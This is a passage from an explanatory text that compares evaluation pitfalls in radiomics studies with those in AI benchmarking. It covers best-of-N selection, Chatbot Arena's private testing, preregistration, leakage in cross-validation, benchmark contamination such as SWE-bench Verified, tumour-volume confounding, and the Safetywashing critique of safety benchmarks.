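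Developers also choose the prompt, and in the experiments on awareness of being tested, changing it was enough to reverse a trend with model size. They choose the number of attempts, as in the red-teaming study that compared the best of 392 responses with a single one. They also decide how much effort to put into tuning each model. A team may spend weeks adjusting the prompt and harness to its own model, then run a rival's model once with default settings. The gap between the scores then reflects the tuning as well as the models, and a reader who sees only the final settings can't separate the two. The same problem arises in radiomics when a study compares an optimised signature with a simple clinical model that nobody tried to improve.

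*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 such freedoms, from the choice of model to the treatment of refusals, and many leave no trace in a paper. It covers experiments that treat AI models like participants in a psychology study, and it demonstrates the problem using anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro tested all 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies and reported that all of them showed human-like anchoring, or that none did.

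The spread exaggerates how arbitrary the answer is, because some of these choices change the question. One model may be more prone to anchoring than another, just as one type of MRI image may contain more information about a tumour. Choosing a model is therefore different from choosing a rule for outliers, which is a choice about analysis. Still, a claim about "language models" in general needs to hold across most of the models, and a reader shown only three cannot tell whether it does.

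### The best of ten runs

The gain from reporting only the best result is easy to calculate when the runs are equally good and their errors are independent. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a run's score is less than z standard errors above the true value. The best of ten runs falls below that level only if all ten do, which has probability Φ(z)¹⁰. Setting this to one half gives Φ(z) = 0.933 and z = 1.50. In other words, half the time the best run is at least 1.5 standard errors too high. The average excess is slightly larger:

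| Number of equal runs | Average excess of the best, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The first few extra runs therefore bring most of the gain. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and a model's true success rates on them are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the items stay the same, randomness in the answers alone gives a standard error of 4.1 points, and the best of ten runs will be about 6 points too high. With 10,000 items, the gain would be about 0.6 points. In radiomics, a useless signature tested on 15 low-grade and 59 high-grade tumours has an expected AUC of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.084. The best of ten such signatures, if their errors were independent, would average 0.63, roughly the C-index that made Aerts and colleagues' 2014 signature famous. Their signature, however, was tested in several separate cohorts.

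### Twenty-seven private versions of a model

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into scores. A 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64% of the votes between the two. The resulting leaderboard became one of the most closely watched in AI.

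In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million of these contests. They found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions of a model at once and only had to publish the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

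They also tested the effect directly by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

A gap of 17 points between identical models is well within chance, since each score had a margin of error of about 21 points (a standard error of about 11). By the table above, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above their true level. Singh and colleagues report larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The simulated versions also differed in true quality, so part of the gain came from finding a better model. Choosing a better model is not a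 statistical error, but a company allowed to test 27 versions still has an advantage over one allowed to test a single version.

The operators disputed much of this. In a public statement, they stressed that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison found this reply disappointing because it did not address the paper's point that a company can look at all its private scores first and then release the model that scored best. According to The Decoder, the operators also defended the practice itself, because they consider it good if testing helps companies fit their models to the preferences of millions of people.

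*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes LMArena's best argument, that the bias soon vanishes after release because new users keep voting. This is right about the part of the gain that comes from luck. If a model enters with 2,000 votes and a score that is 22 points too high by luck, another 2,000 votes will roughly halve the error, and 18,000 will cut it to about 2 points. LMArena, now called Arena, also rejected the figure of 100 points.

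New votes do not remove the advantage of a version chosen to please Arena's voters, such as Meta's Llama 4 entry. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that the entry was customised for human preference. They added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard separately. The customised version's score may have been accurate, but it did not measure the performance of the model that people could download.

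The rules have since become stricter in some respects. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, published a policy requiring a listed model to stay available for at least two weeks. Arena's rules of April 2026 require 30 days. If a company tested the model before release, the model's score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Nobody can stop the test of a public model or hide its score once the test has begun. But companies may still test several unreleased versions and withdraw them, and Arena sends those results only to the company. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently and for a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time.

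### Writing down the analysis in advance

Researchers can give up some of this freedom by preregistering a study, publicly recording their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Some journals go further with Registered Reports, which they accept before anyone knows the results. Pozzi and colleagues cite evidence, mostly from psychology, that 44% of Registered Reports had positive findings, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Part of this very large gap may exist because researchers choose Registered Reports for ideas they are less sure of.

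Vaccaro proposes a version for AI experiments. Researchers would record the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings, the token and retry limits, and the rule for handling refusals. If an LLM judge grades the answers, they would also fix its version and prompt. They would have to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried before choosing one.

According to Vaccaro, Horton and colleagues argue that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a pleasing result. Low cost also makes it easier for others to rerun the experiment with different settings, but reviewers with deadlines seldom do. Published code doesn't solve this, because it usually omits the settings the researchers tried and abandoned.

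It is harder to stop researchers from running the experiment first and registering it afterwards. Disclosing pilot work helps only if they are honest about it. The results of a new drug trial do not exist when the trial is registered, but an AI model can be tested at any time, including before registration. Most radiomics studies have the same weakness, because they use scans that hospitals already have on file. Of the papers that Kocak and colleagues sampled, 95% were retrospective. A registration is more convincing if it comes before the data can exist, for instance before a hospital enrols new patients or an independent group writes new test items.

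Any single registered prompt is also somewhat arbitrary. Vaccaro suggests registering a multiverse, meaning a list of models, prompts and settings and a rule for combining their results. This suits AI evaluation because extra runs are cheap. It would stop a researcher from testing six models and reporting only the three that agreed, but it would not correct a judge that makes the same mistake under every setting.

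Ordinary AI benchmarks already have some of this protection. Radiomics researchers typically choose their own patients, outcome, features and cut-offs, and 91% of the papers in the sample of 149 used private data. A developer who uses an established public benchmark gets the items, the answer key and the scoring rule from somebody else. The developer cannot quietly drop the 20 hardest items or change which answers count as correct, but still controls the prompt, the harness, the number of attempts and the decision to publish. Safety tests that a developer designs for its own model, with its own requests and judge, have much less of this protection. Public benchmarks have a different weakness because developers can see the items before the test.

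## Test data that leak into model building

Preregistration doesn't help if the planned analysis is faulty. One common fault is leakage, in which information from the test data affects the model, or the choices made in building it, before the test. Leakage usually makes the score too high, and testing more patients in the same way doesn't remove the error. This mistake is easy to make in radiomics because one research group usually has all the data from the start.

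### How cross-validation works

A group with 100 patients can't easily set many aside for a test. Cross-validation lets it use every patient for both building and testing. The group divides the patients into five "folds" of 20, builds a model on four folds and predicts the outcomes in the fifth. It repeats this until it has tested on each fold once. Every patient then has a prediction from a model built without that patient, and the group calculates one AUC from all 100 predictions. It then builds a final model on all 100 patients and reports that AUC as an estimate of how well the final model will perform.

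The cross-validation estimate is valid only if the group repeats every model-building step in each round, using no data from the fold it is about to test on. Most errors happen when the group carries out one step on all 100 patients first, because that step looks like mere preparation.

### Selecting features too early

Suppose 1,000 features are all random numbers, so none can predict anything. In 100 patients, the best one will typically, by luck, have a correlation of about 0.33 with the outcome.

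If the group picks this feature before dividing the patients, the chance correlation extends to all of them and also averages about 0.33 in each fold of 20. A model built on the other 80 patients learns the sign of that correlation and then predicts the 20 better than chance. The later steps all look correct because the model's weights come from the 80 patients alone. If the group instead picks the best feature using only the 80, that feature's correlation in the remaining 20 averages zero, so the AUC averages 0.5.

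Aydin Demircioğlu, a researcher at University Hospital Essen, has measured several such errors on real data. Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, analysed ten public radiomics datasets twice, selecting features before cross-validation and then within it. The table compares the best model from each approach for five of the datasets:

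| Dataset | Cases | Features | AUC, selection first | AUC, selection within folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 100 | 7,105 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Lung cancer, CT | 183 | 1,004 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Glioma, MRI | 51 | 396 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Lung cancer, PET | 262 | 117 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Prostate cancer, MRI (second set) | 260 | 264 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The wrong order raised the AUC in all ten datasets, by 0.09 on average (range 0.02 to 0.149). The increase tended to be larger in datasets with more features per patient. In the lung CT data, it made a nearly useless model appear reasonably good.

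It is hard to say how often this happens, because many papers describe their methods too vaguely. In *Measuring bias when using cross-validation in radiomics*, Demircioğlu estimates that 10–15% of radiomics studies that rely only on cross-validation make this mistake.

### Creating artificial patients too early

If only 20 of 100 patients have an aggressive tumour, a model can be right 80% of the time by calling every tumour harmless. Researchers often deal with this by oversampling, which adds artificial patients to the smaller group. A popular method called SMOTE takes a real patient x from that group and a similar patient y, also from that group, and creates a new one somewhere between them:

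new = x + u(y − x),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. If x has a feature value of 10, y has 14 and u is 0.25, the artificial patient has 11.

If a research group creates artificial patients from real ones before dividing the data, a real patient may end up in the test fold while a near-copy, already labelled "aggressive", stays in the training data. With hundreds of features, real patients differ a great deal from one another, so the model can classify the test patient correctly just from its resemblance to the near-copy. Some artificial patients also end up in the test fold while the real patients they were made from are in the training data.

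Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, tested this mistake on 15 datasets and found that it raised the AUC by up to 0.34. The error grew with the imbalance between the two groups. In a simulation with random outcomes, where no model can truly beat an AUC of 0.5, oversampling before cross-validation gave AUCs of up to 0.90. Removing patients from the larger group instead of adding artificial ones to the smaller group raised the AUC by at most 0.04.

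Demircioğlu also checked 34 radiomics papers from 2023 and found that five had probably oversampled too early. In another paper, Hinzpeter and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.85 for detecting bone metastases that radiologists cannot see on CT. By their own description, they had oversampled before separating the test patients. Demircioğlu suggests that the true AUC could be 0.65 to 0.70, though this estimate is based on the size of the imbalance, not a reanalysis of the data.

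### Choosing a model by its own test score

Researchers can keep every step inside the folds and still report too high an AUC. In radiomics, they usually try many combinations of feature-selection method, number of features and type of model. If they cross-validate each combination and report the highest AUC, they have used the same patients to choose the model and to evaluate it. This is the winner's curse again, because the chosen combination scored highest partly by happening to suit those folds.

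Nested cross-validation avoids this with a second loop. In each round, the group runs cross-validation within the training folds to choose a combination, then tests it on the fold it set aside. This takes many times more computing. In 2021, Wainer and Cawley argued that the extra work was unnecessary for most practical purposes, because the two methods gave much the same results on the datasets they tried. Those datasets had more cases than features, which is rarely true in radiomics.

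Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, repeated the comparison on 32 radiomics datasets, each with more than 100 patients. Demircioğlu split each dataset in half, ran a validation method on one half, and then tested the resulting model on the other. The whole procedure ran ten times per dataset. These are the averages when the final model was rebuilt on all the data in the first half:

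| Validation method | Estimated AUC | AUC on the other half | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, five folds | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary, ten folds | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary, five folds, repeated five times | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Five folds, plus a separate 30% for testing | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Nested, five outer and ten inner folds | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The excess reached 0.13 when Demircioğlu averaged the predictions of the models from the separate folds instead of training a new model. On 110 datasets like those of Wainer and Cawley, ordinary cross-validation overestimated the AUC by only 0.008, so Wainer and Cawley's conclusion was right for their kind of data. Those datasets were also easier, with an average AUC of 0.89. When the real signal is weak, luck has more influence on which combination scores best.

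The bias is large enough to matter in radiomics. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.75, which is 0.25 better than chance, but the real advantage was 0.16, so it overstated the advantage by more than half. The models it chose did as well on the other half of each dataset as those chosen by the stricter methods, so only the reported number was wrong. The excess shrank with more patients, and halving each dataset left fewer patients than the original researchers had, which would make the measured excess too large. But Demircioğlu tried fewer combinations than some groups do, which would make it too small.

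### A fault in many fields

Leaks can also combine within one study. In *Inconsistent Partitioning and Unproductive Feature Associations Yield Idealized Radiomic Models* (2023), Gidwani, Chang and colleagues reviewed radiomics papers for errors that inflate performance and recreated the common ones with randomly generated features. One error was inconsistent partitioning, in which steps such as normalisation, feature selection and final testing do not all use the same split between training and test patients. It raised accuracy to 1.4 times its unbiased level, which would turn 50% into 70%. After they corrected the errors, the AUC was close to 0.5. Because the features were random, the experiment shows how high a score these errors can produce when the data contain no real signal. It does not show that the published signatures were worthless.

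Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews of leakage from 17 fields and counted 294 affected papers. Their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. It includes faults in 39 of the 50 radiomics papers that Gidwani and colleagues assessed. The totals are minimums and don't show how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan gathered whatever reviews they could find instead of sampling papers.

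Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types in three groups. In the first group, researchers fail to keep the training and test data apart, as in the errors above. In the second, the model uses information it should not have, such as prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs when predicting who has high blood pressure. In the third, the test cases differ from the cases the claim is about, for example when the same patients appear in both sets but the claim concerns new patients. Correcting leaks can overturn a field's conclusions. Several papers on predicting civil wars reported that complex models were far better than logistic regression, but the advantage disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan fixed the errors.

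They also explain why test data leak into models more easily in scientific research than in prediction contests. Contest organisers withhold the test data until the contest ends, while a scientist usually has the whole dataset when building the model. A public AI benchmark falls between the two, because people other than the model's developers write it but anyone can see it.

### Two routes into an AI score

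One way test data leak into model building is contamination, in which test items or their answers appear in a model's training data, like a test patient included in the training set. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including many benchmarks and discussions of them, so contamination can happen unintentionally.

Test data can also leak through repeated tuning. A developer tests a model on a public benchmark, changes the training method, tests again, and keeps the changes that raised the score. Even if no test item enters the training data, the developer is choosing a model by its test score, as a radiomics group does when it reports the model that scored best in ordinary cross-validation. Developers can go further and train on new examples that imitate the benchmark, which may raise the score much more than it improves the model's performance on other tasks.

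Test data can leak through contamination or tuning, and each needs its own remedy. Removing test items from the training data prevents contamination but not tuning. Keeping the items secret makes both harder, but *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that secrecy doesn't remove the incentive for selective reporting of the kind seen on Chatbot Arena.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks is a real bug from one of 12 public software projects, so the bug reports and fixes are online. A model's repair passes if it satisfies tests based on the project's own fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide by a research group that runs the benchmark, describes deleting each project's later history before evaluating a model, which could otherwise look up the fix while working.

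OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software developers screened the tasks for faults. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The first reason was faulty grading. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair and so rejected other correct solutions. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not specify.

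The 138 tasks were not a random sample, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500, and the others may contain more faults. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5–10%. If those 82 tasks were impossible to solve fairly and all the rest were sound, the highest fair score would be about 84%, close to the best published score of 80.9%.

The second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that was not specified in the description, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which software version had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different developers about every task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little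 more than the task's ID number.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not measure how many points this added to their scores. The two faults are worse together, because a model can pass a test that requires a name the task description doesn't mention only by guessing the name or remembering it. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory of the tasks.

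OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. Within months it withdrew that advice too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some of their tests were too strict, and others were so weak that incomplete fixes passed.

SWE-bench Verified also has weak tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the benchmark's tasks, and the scores of the top five agents fell by an average of 14.6 points. The leader dropped to fifth. All of the top 30 agents changed rank, though small changes in score are enough for that when scores are close together.

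### Fresh and private versions of old benchmarks

A new set of similar items gives a more direct measure of leakage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the gap for a model as

gap = score on the public items − score on matched items that nobody has released.

The gap includes the effects of contamination, tuning, and any difference in difficulty, so the two sets need to be equally hard.

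Early studies that tested models on new data found large drops in scores but fairly stable rankings. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had tuned their models against for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, which the researchers attributed mostly to slightly harder images, but the order of the models barely changed. In 2024, another team wrote GSM1k, a private test set designed to match the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Several model families did worse on it, by up to 13% according to *NitiBench+* (2026), a legal benchmark paper that cites the result.

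Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used existing results to compare how 47 public models ranked on the original questions from four benchmarks and on reworded versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With entirely new questions of the same kind, the correlation was 0.972.

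Xiao and Cheng's method can detect contamination. Their data included small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. After correction for the difficulty of the rewording, these models scored an average of 19 points higher on the original questions than on the reworded ones. One of them fell ten places in the GSM8K ranking when the questions were reworded. Models trained only on the benchmarks' official practice data, which served as a negative control, showed no such advantage.

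However, the 47 models date from 2024 or earlier. The method also cannot detect contamination that affects all models equally, so its results are better evidence about how models rank than about their scores. Rankings stay accurate if every model has memorised about the same amount, but that may not be true of models developed later.

Some newer AI models can reproduce questions from the tests used to evaluate them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public "base" models, which developers have trained on text but not yet turned into assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions from the same test and their correct answers, and even copied a typing error. It reproduced 96% of the programming benchmark HumanEval and 85% of the science quiz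 OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0% of OpenBookQA.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. The new ranking reflects how much each model had memorised rather than how able it is. ERNIE had reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, so it could score at most 14.6% after the adjustment. It scored 14.2%, which means it answered about 97% of the remaining questions correctly. Either it is good at such questions or it had memorised those too without reproducing them.

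The same paper reports a test that may have detected tuning. DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks that, according to Epoch AI, its developers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. When the requirements or starting code were changed in 89 of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have learned the benchmark's style better than the skill it tests, or the altered tasks may simply be harder. Xiao and Cheng found that rewording one benchmark, HellaSwag, lowered even uncontaminated models' scores by about 21 points. A drop is evidence of leakage only if it is larger than an uncontaminated model's would be, and the DeepSWE comparison did not include an uncontaminated model.

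Some newer benchmarks have a private part from the start. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations on its public and private halves and found nearly the same ranking on both (r = 0.97). GIM's public half has had little time to leak, so this result is reassuring about GIM but not about older benchmarks. NitiBench+ has a published part, a secret part for the leaderboard, and a third part held in reserve in case the secret one leaks. A new model that does much better on the published part than on the secret one has probably trained on the published items.

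### Who can inspect the split

A radiomics group that finds it selected features outside its cross-validation folds can move that step inside them and rerun the analysis, because it has all the data. An outside evaluator usually cannot see an AI model's training data, and developers seldom disclose how much of it overlaps with the benchmarks they report. Even a developer who finds test items in the training data cannot cheaply retrain a large model without them.

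Outsiders therefore have to look for contamination in the model's behaviour, which can confirm it more easily than rule it out. A model that reproduces a long test item word for word was almost certainly trained on it, but a model that doesn't may still have learned from the item. Outsiders can, however, write new test items, whereas radiomics researchers have to wait for new patients.

Like these outsiders, readers of radiomics papers often cannot check for leaks themselves, because authors can check the split but rarely share what others would need to do so. In six papers from 2023, Demircioğlu suspected early oversampling or could not rule it out. Only one came with shared data, and the patients' outcomes were missing.

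## Radiomics models that measured tumour size, and safety tests that track general ability

A study can avoid leakage, include enough patients and report its analysis honestly, and still be wrong about what its model measures. The usual cause is a confounder, a third quantity linked to both the model's input and the outcome. In radiomics the most troublesome confounder is tumour size. Large tumours tend to be more dangerous, and many features meant to describe texture rise and fall with size. In AI safety tests the most likely counterpart is general ability, because a more able model may score better for reasons that have little to do with safety.

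### The same score from scrambled scans

*Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, by Mattea Welch and colleagues, reanalysed the famous four-feature signature of 2014. Hugo Aerts, who had led the original study, was a co-author. According to *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics*, a German commentary by Putz and Fietkau (2021), the reanalysis used data from the 422 lung cancer patients on whom Aerts had built the signature and from 527 patients with head-and-neck cancer. Welch's team computed the features with PyRadiomics, an open-source package, fitted a new model, and tested it on the head-and-neck patients, where it had a C-index of 0.64.

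As a negative control, they then moved the voxels of each scan to random positions but left the tumour outline where it was. The outline still enclosed the same number of voxels, but the image inside it was now noise, with no texture. If the signature depended on texture, its C-index should have dropped towards 0.5.

With scrambled scans, the signature again scored 0.64 in the head-and-neck patients, and it scored 0.60 in the lung patients. Tumour volume alone also scored 0.64 in the head-and-neck patients, and the difference between volume and the signature was not statistically significant (p = 0.90).

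Three of the four features followed volume closely, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.99, where 1 means the same order of patients. The texture feature, grey level non-uniformity, and its wavelet-filtered version both had correlations of at least 0.97, which also made them near-duplicates of each other. When Welch and colleagues adjusted the features for volume, the correlations fell and so did the features' ability to predict survival. The fourth feature, compactness, which describes shape, correlated only weakly with volume (−0.38) and still helped to predict survival when volume was already in the model.

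### How a texture feature ends up measuring size

Most of this follows from the formulas. "Energy", for example, is the sum of the squared brightness of every voxel in the tumour, so a tumour with twice as many voxels of the same brightness has twice the energy.

Grey level non-uniformity is less obvious. It counts runs, which are unbroken lines of voxels with the same grey level, and equals

Σ rᵢ² / R,

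where rᵢ is the number of runs at grey level i and R is the total number of runs. Take an invented tumour of 1,000 voxels with two grey levels and 200 runs at each. Its non-uniformity is (200² + 200²)/400 = 200. A tumour twice the size with exactly the same texture has 400 runs at each level, and its non-uniformity is 400. Scrambling breaks up the longer runs, so the smaller tumour would have about 500 runs instead of 400 and the larger about 1,000 instead of 800. Their values become roughly 250 and 500. Both numbers have changed, but the larger tumour still scores twice as high, and the C-index depends only on the order.

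Benjamin Haibe-Kains, another of Welch's co-authors, heads BHKLab, whose *Usage Guide* lists the weights that a signature with the same four features uses to predict risk. The weight for non-uniformity is 0.0000495. If a tumour doubles in size and its non-uniformity rises from 5,000 to 10,000, that rise adds 0.25 to its score, which in a Cox model means a 28% higher predicted risk of death at any given time. This figure excludes energy and the wavelet feature, which also rise.

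Aerts and colleagues selected features for their stability and their ability to predict survival, and volume does well on both counts, so it is a little unfair to call this carelessness. Welch and colleagues think the selection process therefore favoured volume-dependent features without anyone noticing, while genuine texture features dropped out as too unstable or too weak. Removing one volume-dependent feature may not help much, because another usually behaves like it. *Machine learning helps identifying volume confounding effects* examined 841 features from public lung and head-and-neck datasets and found that over 80% of them had large correlations with one another.

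### Why external validation did not catch it

By the time of the reanalysis, papers had validated the signature in three more sets of patients, including one from Canada and one of 293 Germans with head-and-neck cancer. Many people took this as a sign that radiomics would soon be ready for use in hospitals.

Suppose that in one hospital 60% of patients with large tumours die within two years, compared with 30% of those with small ones. With 100 patients in each group, a score that only records "large" or "small" has an AUC of 0.65. In a second hospital, on another continent and with another make of scanner, large tumours are just as dangerous, so the AUC is again 0.65. Overfitting and leakage usually cause performance to fall on new patients, but confounding by tumour size doesn't here, because size predicts death in both hospitals.

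Volume may pass external validation more easily than real texture would, because the scanner and its settings affect it less. So if the signature measured volume, one would expect it to succeed in one country after another, as it did, although that success seemed to support the texture theory.

External validation tests whether a score predicts the outcome, and this signature did. A doctor who used it would have been right, on average, about which patients were at higher risk. It was a mistake to explain the prediction by saying that the signature picked up a mix of cell populations inside the tumour, and to believe that a hospital would gain much from computing it.

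Putz and Fietkau caution that Aerts had used different software, so the feature values in the reanalysis were probably not the same, and that the reanalysis used head-and-neck patients who were not from the 2014 study. They conclude that volume explains at least most of the signature's performance, which is slightly weaker than Welch's conclusion that brightness and texture were irrelevant.

### The control repeated on nearly 3,000 tumours

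Scott, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An open-source foundation for head and neck radiomics*, applied the same idea to RADCURE, the largest public collection of head-and-neck cancer scans. They computed 1,317 features for each of 2,988 tumours in 2,949 patients, using the real scans and two kinds of negative control. One control shuffled the voxels, and the other replaced them with random values drawn from the scan's own range of brightness. The second is harsher because it also destroys the proportions of bright and dark voxels.

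They then split 2,400 of the tumours into training and test groups and ran survival models on the test group: Welch's model with its existing weights, the same four features with weights refitted to RADCURE, and an older model by Kwan and colleagues for cancers of the oropharynx, the part of the throat behind the mouth. Performance was similar whether the features came from real scans or from the controls, and a model with only tumour volume did about as well. This is stronger evidence than the original reanalysis in one respect, because it covers more patients and a second published model.

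The laboratory turned the method into free software. Scott's *Radiomic Extraction and Analysis for DICOM Images (READII)* lists three ways to scramble a scan: shuffling the voxels, replacing them with random values, or replacing them with values drawn at random from the originals. A user can apply each to the whole image, to the tumour alone or to everything except the tumour, which makes nine controls. Scrambling one region at a time can show where in the scan a model gets its information, but scrambling the whole image cannot. If a model performs just as well when the tumour is scrambled but fails when its surroundings are, it was using something outside the tumour, perhaps the state of the nearby tissue.

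A successor pipeline, READII-2-ROQC, puts these controls into a standard sequence of steps. According to BHKLab's *Data Sources*, it uses RADCURE, the 422 lung patients from the 2014 study, a public set of 137 head-and-neck patients, and scans of a phantom. A group with a new signature can therefore run the controls on patients from well-known datasets before making any claims.

Researchers can also use scrambling to remove features before they build a model. *A multicenter study on radiomic features from T2-weighted images* (2020) did this with MRI scans of a pelvic phantom. It computed each feature before and after scrambling and measured the agreement with the ICC. A high ICC here counts against a feature, because a texture feature that barely changes when all texture is lost is measuring something else. The study also looked for features whose rank correlation with a shape feature, such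 as volume, was above 0.8. A feature that failed both tests was a candidate for removal, however repeatable it was.

### What is left once size is accounted for

The simplest safeguard needs no scrambling. A research group can put tumour volume and the usual clinical predictors into one model, add the radiomic signature, and see how much the C-index improves. Aerts and colleagues did make this comparison in 2014:

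| Cohort | Volume alone | Volume plus signature |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Head-and-neck cancer, first cohort | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Head-and-neck cancer, second cohort | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The improvements were statistically significant, but they amount to one to three more correctly ordered pairs out of every 100 comparable pairs. A C-index of 0.65 to 0.69, when chance is 0.5, suggests a much larger gain. Readers can't make this comparison for 44% of the radiomics papers that Kocak and colleagues sampled, because those papers included no non-radiomic method. A signature from one of them could just be measuring tumour volume, and nothing in the paper would show it.

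Scans do contain useful information beyond tumour size. *A Machine Learning Challenge for Prognostic Modelling in Head and Neck Cancer* (2021) describes a contest in which teams submitted models to predict survival in the RADCURE patients. The predictions of the two models built on handcrafted features had correlations of 0.79 and 0.85 with tumour volume. The best model that used only the images was a neural network, and its correlation with volume was 0.22. Its AUC was 0.77, better than volume alone. That score may be partly luck, since the network was the best of several entries, and we can't tell from the weak correlation what the network did use. But it cannot simply have been measuring volume. The later published version, *Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer*, notes that the top models had a low but nonzero correlation with volume, which makes sense because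 volume is informative and a good model ought to make some use of it.

Handcrafted features can keep some signal too. *Uncontrolled Confounders May Lead to False or Overvalued Radiomics Signature* studied patients with the most common type of kidney cancer and removed features that depended on tumour size or slice thickness. Size-dependent features made up 473 of the original 1,160, according to *Enhancing the stability of CT radiomics across different volume of interest sizes*. The signature built from the remaining features divided the patients into two groups that differed in survival and recurrence. However, the groups also differed in tumour stage, which doctors already record, so this doesn't establish that the signature would give doctors any new information.

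In *Impact of image filtering and assessment of volume-confounding effects*, Volpe, Isaksson and colleagues concluded that radiomic features in lung cancer complement tumour volume but depend heavily on it. They also suspect that the features carry less information in small tumours, which would be a problem because early lung cancers are mostly small.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made a similar criticism of AI safety benchmarks. They argued that many largely measure general ability, so a developer could train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

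They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model, and used this sum as each model's capability score. It accounted for 70.8% of all the variation, so models that were good at one kind of test were mostly good at the others. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark.

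The clearest figures are for benchmarks of "alignment", which here means how well a model's answers match people's preferences. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by an LLM judge, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability, and scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, had a correlation of 0.62. The correlations with training compute were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.62.

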